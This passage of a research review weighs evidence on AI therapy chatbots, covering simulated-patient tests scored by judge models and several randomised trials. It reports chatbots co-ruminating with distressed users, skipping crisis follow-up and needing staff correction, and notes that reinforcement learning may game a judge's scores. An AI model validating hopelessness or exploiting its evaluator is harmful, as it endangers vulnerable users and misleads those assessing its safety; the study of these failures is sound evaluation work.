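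The transcripts explain some of the numbers. In a Character.AI conversation, a simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the chatbot kept sending messages about how to move through the tunnel. Later it agreed when the patient described their mind as a machine for producing pain. Steenstra and colleagues call this co-rumination, which means going over bad feelings repeatedly without looking for a solution. Many of the replies sound attentive, so a test that scored one reply at a time could easily miss the problem.

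Min and colleagues looked for a different failure that can develop over many sessions, advice that comes too early in a person's recovery. Halfway through most of their 60-session runs, the simulated person had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers then judged whether the assistant's later advice suited the person's stage of recovery. Recommending long-term plans to someone still in acute distress, for example, counted as premature. In the sessions after a crisis, advice was premature in 7.4% of the turns that contained it, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same runs.

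The assistant said something clearly unhelpful in only about 2% of the crisis and later sessions, but it much more often left out support that clinicians expected, such as checking in again or planning next steps. When the person never brought the crisis up again, omissions occurred in 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts and 83% for anxiety, compared with 31% and 67% when the person did. A safety test that checks only for harmful statements would give this assistant an excellent score despite these omissions.

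Simulated patients can also help to train a chatbot. Huang and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for high scores from their judge model and penalised it for safety failures. Clinicians then rated 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The average skill score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 38% to 20%. The trained model still failed to address a crisis in a fifth of conversations, down from half, which is far too often for an unsupervised product.

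Tahir compared ways of training an even smaller model on only 50 synthetic ACT transcripts. Versions trained to prefer better replies over worse ones scored about 0.5 standard deviations above the original model on faithfulness to ACT, while versions trained only to imitate the transcripts scored below it. This is a sensible way to choose a training method, but a 0.5 standard deviation difference in a judge's scores is not comparable to an effect size of 0.5 in a depression trial, where the standard deviation measures how much patients' symptoms vary.

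### How reliable the scores are

Researchers need to know how well human experts agree before trusting a judge model. Experts agree only moderately on a therapist's skill. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the average correlation between the two clinicians was 0.58, where 1 would mean that they ranked the conversations identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The judge model's average correlation with the clinicians was 0.56, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is impressive for the model, but such moderate agreement limits how much either the model's or the clinicians' scores can show.

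The clinicians agreed least about guided discovery, in which a therapist helps patients draw their own conclusions, and about the use of CBT techniques. Huang and colleagues reasonably dropped both skills from the training reward, because a model learns very little from a noisy reward, but both are central to CBT.

Scores also depend on the judge model. Three judge models scored the same 30 conversations with the untrained chatbot, and their averages were 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. All three scored the trained version higher, but with a pass mark of 0.4, the untrained chatbot would have passed with one judge and failed with the other two. A regulator who wanted a pass mark would also have to specify the judge model, and recalibrate the mark whenever the model's maker changed the model.

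The most encouraging evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who gave their judge 133 real sessions led by human counsellors. The compilers of the dataset had already labelled each session as high or low quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 and the low-quality ones 0.13, with little overlap. But telling good counselling from bad is easier than ranking two competent chatbots, and the labels don't record whether the clients got better.

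Sabour and colleagues report much less encouraging results. Human raters and a judge model scored the simulated patients, not the therapists, on qualities such as coherence and realistic resistance. The human raters ranked the PatientAct simulator first on all five qualities. The judge model ranked one rival first on coherence and on the pace at which the patient opened up, and another first on resistance. The correlation between the judge model's scores and the human raters' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.37 across the five qualities.

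The researchers then removed the steps in which PatientAct works out an emotional reaction before speaking. The judge scored this simpler version higher on every quality while the human raters scored it lower, so a developer who relied on the judge would have kept the worse simulator. This is possibly because the judge and the simulators used models from the same family, and the judge may score text higher when it resembles its own. Tahir's study has a similar weakness, because its judge was a version of Mistral-Large, which had also written the training transcripts.

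A judge can also let one impression affect several scores. In Tahir's study, scores for empathy and faithfulness to ACT correlated at up to 0.87. Tahir warns that a single model rated both, which may have inflated the correlation. If so, reporting the two scores separately adds very little information.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, used 154 recorded counselling sessions instead of simulated patients. They had a small version of GPT-4o write its own reply at each of the therapists' 3,706 turns. One automated measure compared the wording and meaning of the two replies, and a second rated how well the model's reply suited the conversation. The model averaged 0.29 on similarity and 0.72 on suitability, and the correlation between the two measures was −0.01. The low correlation is not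 a problem in itself, because the measures are meant to capture different things, but a company could publish whichever score looked better. The study also cannot show how a client would have reacted to the model, because the clients in the recordings were always responding to the human therapist.

Realism is hard to establish too. Steenstra and colleagues asked nine people, six of them professionals, to rate sessions for realism, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The simulated patients' answers to standard questionnaires also closely matched their profiles, but this check is somewhat circular because the model was given the profile, including a hopelessness score, before it answered questions about hopelessness. Min and colleagues found that reviewers judged 87.9% of simulated messages and 88.0% of real ones to be faithful to the profile. This is good evidence that the simulated people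 write like the originals, but it does not show that they would respond to therapy like them.

### From a good transcript to a recovered patient

When a company cites a transcript score as evidence that its chatbot works, it is using the score as a surrogate outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the benefit patients care about. Medicine uses surrogates when the real benefit takes years to appear, and sometimes they mislead badly. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors expected the drugs to save lives because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

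To validate a surrogate, researchers therefore need to show that patients with better surrogate scores go on to do better, and that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the real outcome by a predictable amount. They can only establish this with a set of randomised trials that measure both the surrogate and the real outcome. The result then applies to similar patients, products and lengths of follow-up. A transcript score that predicted depression at eight weeks might not predict relapse at a year.

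The link from ratings to recovery can be weak even if every step along the way is real. Suppose that expert ratings of a conversation have a correlation of 0.5 with the patient's bond with the therapist, and that the bond has a correlation of 0.28 with improvement. Both figures are assumptions, though the second is plausible for human therapy. If ratings are linked to improvement only through the bond, the correlations multiply:

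0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14

A correlation of 0.14 means that the ratings explain about 2% (0.14²) of the variation in improvement. If you picked two patients at random, the one with the higher-rated conversation would improve more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a judge model replaced the expert, and its scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the expert's, the correlation with improvement would fall to about 0.08 and the share explained to 0.6%.

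The 2% figure would be too low if ratings also predict improvement by other routes, for example because a skilled therapist teaches techniques that work whether or not the patient feels a bond. The figure also describes individual patients, while a developer compares whole systems. Averaging hundreds of conversations removes much of the noise, so ratings might separate a good system from a bad one fairly well. But averaging cannot fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. Mental health professionals who examined the results of Steenstra and colleagues noticed that the Character.AI persona had high ratings from its simulated patients along with many adverse events. One of them recalled that early in their own career, clients liked them but their results were poor.

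The more basic problem is that a simulated patient has no real condition to recover from. In most of these tests the patient exists only during the conversation, so it cannot practise a skill on a bad day, lose its job, start an antidepressant or forget to log in. CBT relies on homework between sessions, and the judge can score whether the chatbot assigned any, but the simulated patient cannot do it.

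Steenstra and colleagues tried to fill this gap in the most ambitious of the five studies. After each session, a model writes a diary of the patient's week and chooses which adverse events happened, including relapse, leaving treatment and suicide. The clinicians rated this part highest, giving it 4.27 out of 5 for making clinical sense.

Each diary may be plausible, but the totals are much harder to believe. The booklet group had 30 patients for at most four weeks each, so its 489 adverse events amount to at least four per patient per week. Across the five groups in the table, 13 of 150 simulated patients, or nearly 9%, died by suicide within about a month. Real treatment services for drinking problems lose a far smaller share of their patients. The model that wrote the diaries had also read the session transcript, so it may have written the consequences that people expect from bad therapy.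 The ranking of the chatbots could still be right, but the simulation can't confirm it.

Min and colleagues instead scripted the course of recovery. When a simulated person returned to the crisis, the software randomly picked one of four scripts: recovering, stalled, ambivalent, or claiming to be fine while showing signs of distress. This was a good way to test how the assistant responds to each situation, but it meant the assistant could hardly cause a recovery or a relapse.

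None of the five studies compared its simulated results with outcomes in real patients, and none claims to show lasting benefit. Steenstra and colleagues call their measure of harm a proxy and say their test is not enough to prove safety. They add that four sessions may be too few to reveal a gradual loss of trust. Huang and colleagues had an outside clinician rate 20 of their conversations, but say this does not establish clinical effectiveness. Tahir did not assess changes in symptoms over time, and Min and colleagues did not measure wellbeing or safety. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether more realistic simulated patients lead to better evaluations of therapists, which is the main reason to want such patients.

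Training programs for human therapists have long used actors to play patients. Steenstra and colleagues report that reviews have found sparse and mixed evidence linking a therapist's skill in role-play to the outcomes of real clients. They also report that no study has shown that tests with actors can predict harm from therapy. Simulated patients could be better predictors than actors, but their developers would have to demonstrate it.

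Researchers could score ten versions of a therapy chatbot with simulated patients, randomly assign real patients to the versions, and check whether those with higher scores produced more recoveries and less deterioration months later. This would be expensive, because an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 between two versions requires roughly 400 people per version, or about 4,000 for all ten. Even then, researchers would have only ten versions from which to estimate how scores relate to outcomes.

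A score that predicts outcomes reasonably well may stop doing so once developers optimise for it, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. Huang and colleagues tested two crude forms of this by adding CBT jargon to the therapist's replies in 320 sessions and, separately, making the replies longer. Neither change raised the judge's score, which is reassuring, as is the improvement in the clinicians' ratings. But reinforcement learning can find tricks that the researchers didn't think to test, and clinicians reading a transcript could be misled by some of them too. The same problem affects any test that developers can optimise for, including the competency tests that the FDA has proposed.

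### What simulation does well

Simulation is most useful for testing rare and dangerous situations. Researchers cannot ethically provoke a suicidal crisis in a volunteer to see how a chatbot responds, and in an ordinary trial they might wait years for enough crises to study. Min and colleagues staged a crisis in two thirds of their 14,256 runs.

Because researchers write the staged crisis into the script, they can also count every miss, which a company can't easily do in real use. If a chatbot responded properly to 3,000 independent staged crises, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for crises of that kind. The crises must be independent, though, and simulating the same person hundreds of times with a different tone of voice is not equivalent to testing hundreds of people. All of the runs by Min and colleagues came from 22 people's histories, and the team sensibly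 based its statistics on those 22.

Simulated patients also let researchers test different versions of a model on identical patients. No trial can do this, because the first version a real patient tries changes them before the next. Tahir gave the same 150 patient profiles to all six versions of the model. Identical profiles remove one large source of noise, so fairly small differences between versions become visible. The tests are also cheap enough to repeat with every update, whereas the results of a year-long trial may apply to a version that the company has already replaced.

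A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a pass. If a chatbot agrees with a simulated patient who says they are worthless, it could do the same with a real one. Steenstra and colleagues argue that such behaviour is reason enough to keep a model off the market, even if the simulated patient wasn't perfectly realistic. That seems right, and it makes simulation a good first screen before a trial with real people.

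The simulations don't show how often this failure would happen with real patients. Some of the clinicians thought the worst conversations sounded like two AIs stuck in a loop, trading metaphors for longer than most real patients would. A real patient might have logged off early, or might have been writing at two in the morning and taken every word seriously.

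## Randomised trials lasting weeks

A simulated patient cannot recover, so evidence that chatbots relieve depression has to come from trials with people. The table lists six randomised trials of generative chatbots, five of which tested products meant to improve mental health. In the sixth, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a general-purpose chatbot affects loneliness and dependence. The last column shows how much further the average PHQ-9 score fell in the chatbot group than in the comparison group by the end of treatment.

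| Chatbot | Participants | Length of use | Last measurement | Comparison group | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder | 4 weeks with daily prompts, then 4 without | Week 8 | Waitlist | 3.5 points at week 4 |
| Woebot, generative version | 160 adults | 2 weeks | Week 2 | Rule-based Woebot | Not an outcome |
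| Limbic Care | 540 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety | 6 weeks | Week 6 | Workbook with the same content | 0.2 points |
| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | Week 3 | No treatment, and ChatGPT | 2.7 points against no treatment, 0.2 against ChatGPT |
| Kai | 995 distressed university students | 12 weeks | 3 months after treatment | Waitlist, and group therapy | 2.0 points against the waitlist, 0.7 against group therapy |
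| ChatGPT (OpenAI and MIT) | Nearly 1,000 adults | 4 weeks | Week 4 | Other versions of ChatGPT | Not an outcome |

The chatbots did 2.0 to 3.5 points better than no treatment. Against another treatment or another chatbot, their advantage was 0.7 points or less.

### Therabot against a waitlist

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to a summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a Dartmouth research centre. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside review, reports that 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, so many had more than one problem. Participants reported these symptoms themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic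 Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), although the university's announcement describes the participants as diagnosed.

The researchers gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on an eight-week waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks to start a conversation, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. By week four, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot users and by 2.63 on the waitlist. By week eight, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points.

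The changes in score had a standard deviation of about 6, so the difference at week four is an effect size of nearly 0.6. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of scores before treatment would probably give a larger effect size, because the researchers admitted only people with marked symptoms, whose starting scores are more alike.

Only 7 of the 210 people dropped out over the eight weeks, so dropout can't explain the result. Users sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days and spent about six hours with the app, but individual totals ranged from 1 to 1,557 messages.

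The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot and rated their own symptoms. About 27% were already receiving other treatment, and 17 people had both medication and psychotherapy. Random assignment should spread these people fairly evenly between the two groups, but it can't show how well Therabot works for someone with no other care. Roughly 60% of participants had a university degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy study are probably more open to AI than most patients.

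### Where a 51% fall comes from

The trial's most widely quoted result is a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, reports this figure along with reductions of 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. The 51% compares Therabot users' scores after eight weeks with their scores before they started. The calculation leaves out the waitlist group, and the result is not the percentage of patients who recovered.

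The waitlist group's percentage improvement can be estimated from the published changes. If a fall of 7.93 points is 51%, the Therabot users started at about 15.5. Random assignment should have given the waitlist group a similar starting score, so its fall of 4.22 points was about 27%. The difference between the groups was therefore about 24 percentage points, and people improved a little over half as much without the chatbot as with it.

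Some of the people on the waitlist would have recovered naturally, and others were receiving treatment elsewhere. Part of the fall in their scores is also due to regression to the mean. A trial that admits only people with high scores will admit some who happened to score unusually high that day, and their next score will tend to be lower. Suppose the people who answer an advertisement have an average PHQ-9 score of 8, and those who score high enough to enter the trial have an average of 15. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.84, the expected average on a second test is 8 + 0.84 × (15 − 8), or 13.9. The group would seem to improve by 1.1 points even if nobody's depression had changed.

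Jacobson said in the announcement that the results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. No participant received therapy from a human as part of the trial, so the claim depends on comparing Therabot users with patients in other studies, who had different starting scores and comparison groups. In its summary, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reasonably calls for a trial with an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy that takes the same amount of time.

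### Chatbots against workbooks and other chatbots

Limbic, the company behind Unpacked, tested a different app called Limbic Care against a PDF workbook containing the same CBT exercises and lessons. The researchers recruited 540 US adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants had symptoms above a clinical threshold, weren't in psychological therapy and did not report a risk of self-harm. The researchers randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to the workbook. They paid people to complete weekly surveys but not to use either product.

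Over six weeks, the app group opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes in it, while the workbook group opened the PDF 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes. Depression still fell by almost the same amount, 2.97 points with the app and 2.81 with the workbook. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, which had started out more anxious, but the rates of improvement did not differ significantly. About 83% of each group answered the final survey.

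Spending 16 minutes with a PDF seems unlikely to have done much for anyone's depression. Time, regression to the mean and the weekly surveys probably produced most of the improvement in both groups. Because the trial had no untreated group, its results can't show whether both treatments worked or neither did.

Limbic's researchers also looked at the 30% of app users who completed at least one guided session, in which the chatbot explores a particular problem and then recommends exercises. People who used this feature more improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, but they chose to use it, so they may have differed from the other users from the start. The researchers also excluded 12 people from the workbook group for using the app, which anyone could download. Excluding them was understandable but slightly weakens the randomisation.

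Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 44 people to ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people set goals and find small steps towards them. Another 60 were told to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 received no treatment. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks.

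Depression scores improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (effect size 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (effect size 0.44). The 0.19-point difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression measure that includes depression's effects on daily life.

The trial found no significant difference between the two chatbots, but it was too small to show that they are equally good. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. The true gap could therefore be nearly as large as either chatbot's advantage over no treatment. A non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is worse than another by no more than a stated margin, would have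 needed far more people.

Attrition was a bigger problem. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants (63%) completed the final survey, but its table of participants lists 76 dropouts (52%), which would leave only 71. On either count, the trial lost more than a third of its participants. Only 39% of the ChatMind group did all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

ChatGPT is a demanding comparison for a company selling a therapy app, because many potential customers already use it. But it is an awkward control for testing whether AI therapy works, because it isn't inert. A general chatbot that responds sympathetically to someone's problems may provide much of what the specialised app does.

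In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot Health, compared two versions of the company's chatbot, Woebot. They assigned 81 people to a version with generative AI and 79 to one that followed written rules. Both versions offered the same exercises, so any difference should come from the generative AI. After two weeks, the groups reported similar satisfaction and a similar bond with the chatbot. The generative version reflected users' problems back more accurately (98% against 69%), but people had more sessions with the rule-based one.

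This trial was also blinded, and the blinding seems to have worked. At the end, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group correctly identified their version. If everyone had to choose between the two, about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative one, so their guesses were almost unrelated to the version they had. The trial shows that researchers can blind participants when both groups talk to a chatbot, but it lasted only two weeks and had no depression outcome, so it can't show whether either version treats depression.

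*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a 12-week trial of Wysa, an AI chatbot, among patients waiting for NHS talking therapy in London. Researchers invited 625 patients, randomised 76 and lost 30 of those to follow-up. The average change in depression score was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 in the control group. The trial was far too small to prove that Wysa has no effect, and the low enrolment suggests that few patients in an ordinary service would take up such an offer.

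Reviews that pool chatbot trials can hide the effect of the comparison group. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, point out that earlier reviews often combined studies with different kinds of comparison. If a review averages a 3.5-point advantage over a waitlist with a 0.2-point advantage over a workbook, the result describes neither comparison and depends on how many waitlist trials researchers happened to run.

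### A waitlist and group therapy in the same trial

Differences between trials could reflect their patients or products as well as their comparison groups. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, tested Kai, which works through WhatsApp or iMessage and combines guided exercises with open conversation. The trial assigned 995 Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Having both an active treatment and a waitlist in the same trial avoids much of this problem.

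*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results, from 977 students. The design, dates and average age match so closely that the two papers almost certainly describe one trial, and counting them as two would double the apparent evidence. Some doubt remains because the ISRCTN registry entry, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*, describes a "two-experiment" trial. The paper on 977 students describes the trial as pre-registered but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began.

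The students' depression was mild on average, with a mean starting PHQ-9 score of 7.9, and only about a third scored 10 or more. In the 977-student analysis, Kai did 1.91 points better than the waitlist at week 12. It did 0.65 points better than group therapy, a difference that did not meet the trial's stricter threshold for significance. Group therapy did 1.25 points better than the waitlist. For the same Kai users, the apparent benefit was therefore about two thirds smaller when the comparison was group therapy instead of the waitlist.

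Kai's results for anxiety look much better than the other groups', but partly because those groups got worse. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, the average changed as follows.

| Group | Before treatment | Week 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's 2-point advantage came from a rise in anxiety scores in the comparison groups. The 12 weeks probably included exams and Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, either of which could have made students more anxious. If so, Kai may have protected its users from some of the strain, which would be a real benefit but a different one from relieving an existing anxiety disorder.

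Group therapy did no better than a waiting list at reducing anxiety, so outperforming it on that outcome was not a demanding test. A licensed psychologist led weekly 90-minute sessions with about 20 students, which is a large group for therapy. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, or about 15 hours. Kai users averaged 82 minutes a week, or about 16 hours over the 12 weeks, so total contact time was similar. Kai was available at any hour and adapted to each student, and the trial can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of what its replies said.

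ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* identifies the lead researcher as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the product. A research assistant with no link to the company carried out the randomisation, which reduces the risk of bias in allocation. In five of the six trials in the first table, people who had developed the chatbot or worked for its maker helped to run the study, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

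### The staff behind the chatbots

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them, according to The Mental Elf's review. They contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. When the software detected such danger, it also showed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line.

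Staff corrected Therabot 13 times, and participants sent roughly 26,000 messages, so there was about one correction for every 2,000 messages. If each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff thought needed correcting. A company could accurately quote either figure, but the rate per person matters more to someone deciding whether to use the product.

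Heinz said in Dartmouth's announcement that the study team had to be equipped to intervene, possibly right away, and that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. The study team supervised participants' use of the software, so the trial's results are evidence about supervised use.

Licensed clinicians also reviewed Kai's conversations in real time when its software flagged signs of acute distress, and they could contact the student. A university release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team available around the clock. Unlike the Therabot staff, these clinicians did not read every reply, so they would have missed a harmful conversation that the software failed to flag.

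The trials of Limbic Care and ChatMind come closest to unsupervised use. No therapist was involved in the Limbic Care trial, but clinical researchers read participants' weekly reports of health problems and could refer people to crisis support. ChatMind directed users to helplines when it detected crisis language, and the ChatGPT group relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards. Neither trial included many people at high risk. The Limbic Care trial excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, and the ChatMind trial excluded people in psychiatric treatment.

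### Harm, loneliness and dependence

The trials reported very different amounts of harm, mostly because they looked for it differently. Limbic's researchers asked participants every week about any new physical or mental health problem, including unrelated ones such as a fall. About 37% of Limbic Care users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 4 of 336 Kai users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy had minor, temporary increases in distress, with no serious events. These rates don't show that Kai was 30 times safer than Limbic Care, and within each trial the two groups' rates were nearly equal.

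Kuta reported no safety incidents, but the trial lost touch with more than a third of its participants. In the Therabot trial, staff found the 15 safety concerns by watching conversations with the chatbot, which the waitlist group didn't have. The trial therefore can't show whether Therabot made suicidal thoughts more or less common.

Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies that Woebot's generative AI wrote and found none that broke their rules against diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers. By the rule of three, the true rate of breaches was probably below about 1 in 700. When a user typed only that they were feeling "hungover", the chatbot replied that drinking too much can mean having a good time and creating memories. The reviewers recorded this as undesired behaviour, but it did not break the rules.

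None of the five treatment trials was designed to test whether people become dependent on chatbots. The OpenAI and MIT researchers did test this, but in ordinary adults rather than patients. They asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, practical or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

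Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less. The experiment can't establish that heavy use does harm, although many people have taken the second result as evidence that it does. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The average fall in loneliness is just as hard to interpret, because there was no group without a chatbot.

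The Kai trial found a similar link between loneliness and use, with the loneliest students spending about 124 minutes a week with Kai and the least lonely about 61. Lonelier students also had larger reductions in anxiety. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that they benefited more because they used Kai more, but rightly call this analysis exploratory. Both studies are consistent with loneliness leading people to use chatbots, whatever effect the chatbots then have on them. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use, but an upper limit would be hard to enforce when other chatbots are freely available.

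### Where the follow-up stops

Together, the trials are good evidence that a few weeks with a chatbot can reduce depression scores more than waiting does, but weak evidence that chatbots do better than a workbook, a group or a general-purpose assistant. They provide little evidence about relapse, because most ended before participants had much time to relapse.

Participants in the Therabot trial could use the chatbot until week eight. The eight-week result, often called a follow-up, therefore shows how people did with fewer reminders, not how they did after treatment. The waitlist group received Therabot after week eight, so a later measurement would have had no untreated group for comparison. In any waitlist trial for depression, researchers can extend a fair comparison only by keeping people with depression waiting longer.

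The Kai researchers kept their waitlist going for about six months and surveyed the students again three months after treatment. The average difference in depression was still 1.79 points between Kai and the waitlist, and a non-significant 0.86 points between Kai and group therapy. Only 629 of the 977 students (64%) answered this follow-up.

The results for students who had started with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more are less encouraging.

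| Group | Below 10 at week 12 | Below 10 three months later, among those who answered | Below 10 three months later, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 46 of 99 (46%) | 29 of 57 (51%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |
| Group therapy | 29 of 110 (26%) | 28 of 73 (38%) | 28 of 110 (25%) |
| Waitlist | 18 of 128 (14%) | 31 of 83 (37%) | 31 of 128 (24%) |

Kai's large lead at week 12 shrank by the follow-up, and the remaining differences were not significant. The waitlist group had partly caught up, as people with depression often do. The last column treats everyone who didn't answer as still depressed, which is too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing students. Among the students in this analysis, 42% of those assigned to Kai and 35% of those on the waitlist were missing. Moving below 10 is also an easier test than reliable recovery, since a student could pass by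 going from 10 to 9.

These figures do not give a relapse rate, because the 29 Kai users who were below 10 at three months may include people who were not among the 46 below 10 at the end of treatment. The researchers would have to report how many of those 46 later got worse. In the online CBT study that followed people for nine months, more than a quarter of those who recovered relapsed, so relapses could be common enough to change the verdict on a product.

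Kelly (2026), in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, reported in July that several Therabot trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use. The earlier trials are becoming dated, since the Woebot study used OpenAI models from before GPT-4 and ChatMind's comparison group used GPT-4o.

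For rare harms, total observation time matters more than any single result. The five treatment trials assigned 889 people to the generative product under test for two to twelve weeks (eight for Therabot), or about 136 person-years in total. If none of those people had suffered a particular serious harm, and the researchers would have noticed it, the rule of three would put its rate below about 2.2 per 100 people per year. More than half of the observation time comes from the Kai trial, which excluded students who were acutely suicidal or psychotic.

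## Evidence from AI used under a clinician's supervision

Some AI systems that work alongside clinicians have been involved in the care of far more patients than the therapy trials enrolled. Their records are hard to use as evidence for unsupervised AI because, as in the Therabot trial, they measure the AI and the clinicians together, and few studies collect the data needed to separate the two.

### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

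*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant built on a large language model in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the assistant and 51 to use only their usual electronic records. The assistant read the officer's notes during the consultation and automatically offered advice, which the officer could accept, change or ignore.

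The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

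The raw percentages slightly favour the comparison group and the adjusted figure favours the AI, probably because the trial randomised officers instead of patients, which left the two groups with very different numbers of patients at each clinic. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading. The adjustment is sensible, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. Still, I would not put much weight on a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and the researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

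Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the officers' notes from the AI group. Patients in that group did not have measurably better health within two weeks, perhaps because so few patients in either group had a treatment failure.

Seventeen patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the AI. The researchers warn that these results don't establish equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in how often such events occur would take more than 100,000 patients.

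A smaller part of the study is more informative about what clinicians add. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert, its most serious warning about an officer's notes. The panel rated the AI's advice as safe or mostly safe in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these decisions justified.

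At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice the panel had rated safe, so the officers' usual mistake was probably to disregard good advice. Officers had the chance to stop the 42 pieces of unsafe advice, but they also lost some of the benefit of the rest. Removing the clinician from a system like this could make care worse in some cases and better in others, and the overall failure rate isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

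### Replies drafted for a therapist to edit

In therapy, the closest equivalent is a model that drafts messages for a therapist to check. Online CBT suits this arrangement because its therapists already spend much of their time writing to patients. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of such drafts for functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains well.

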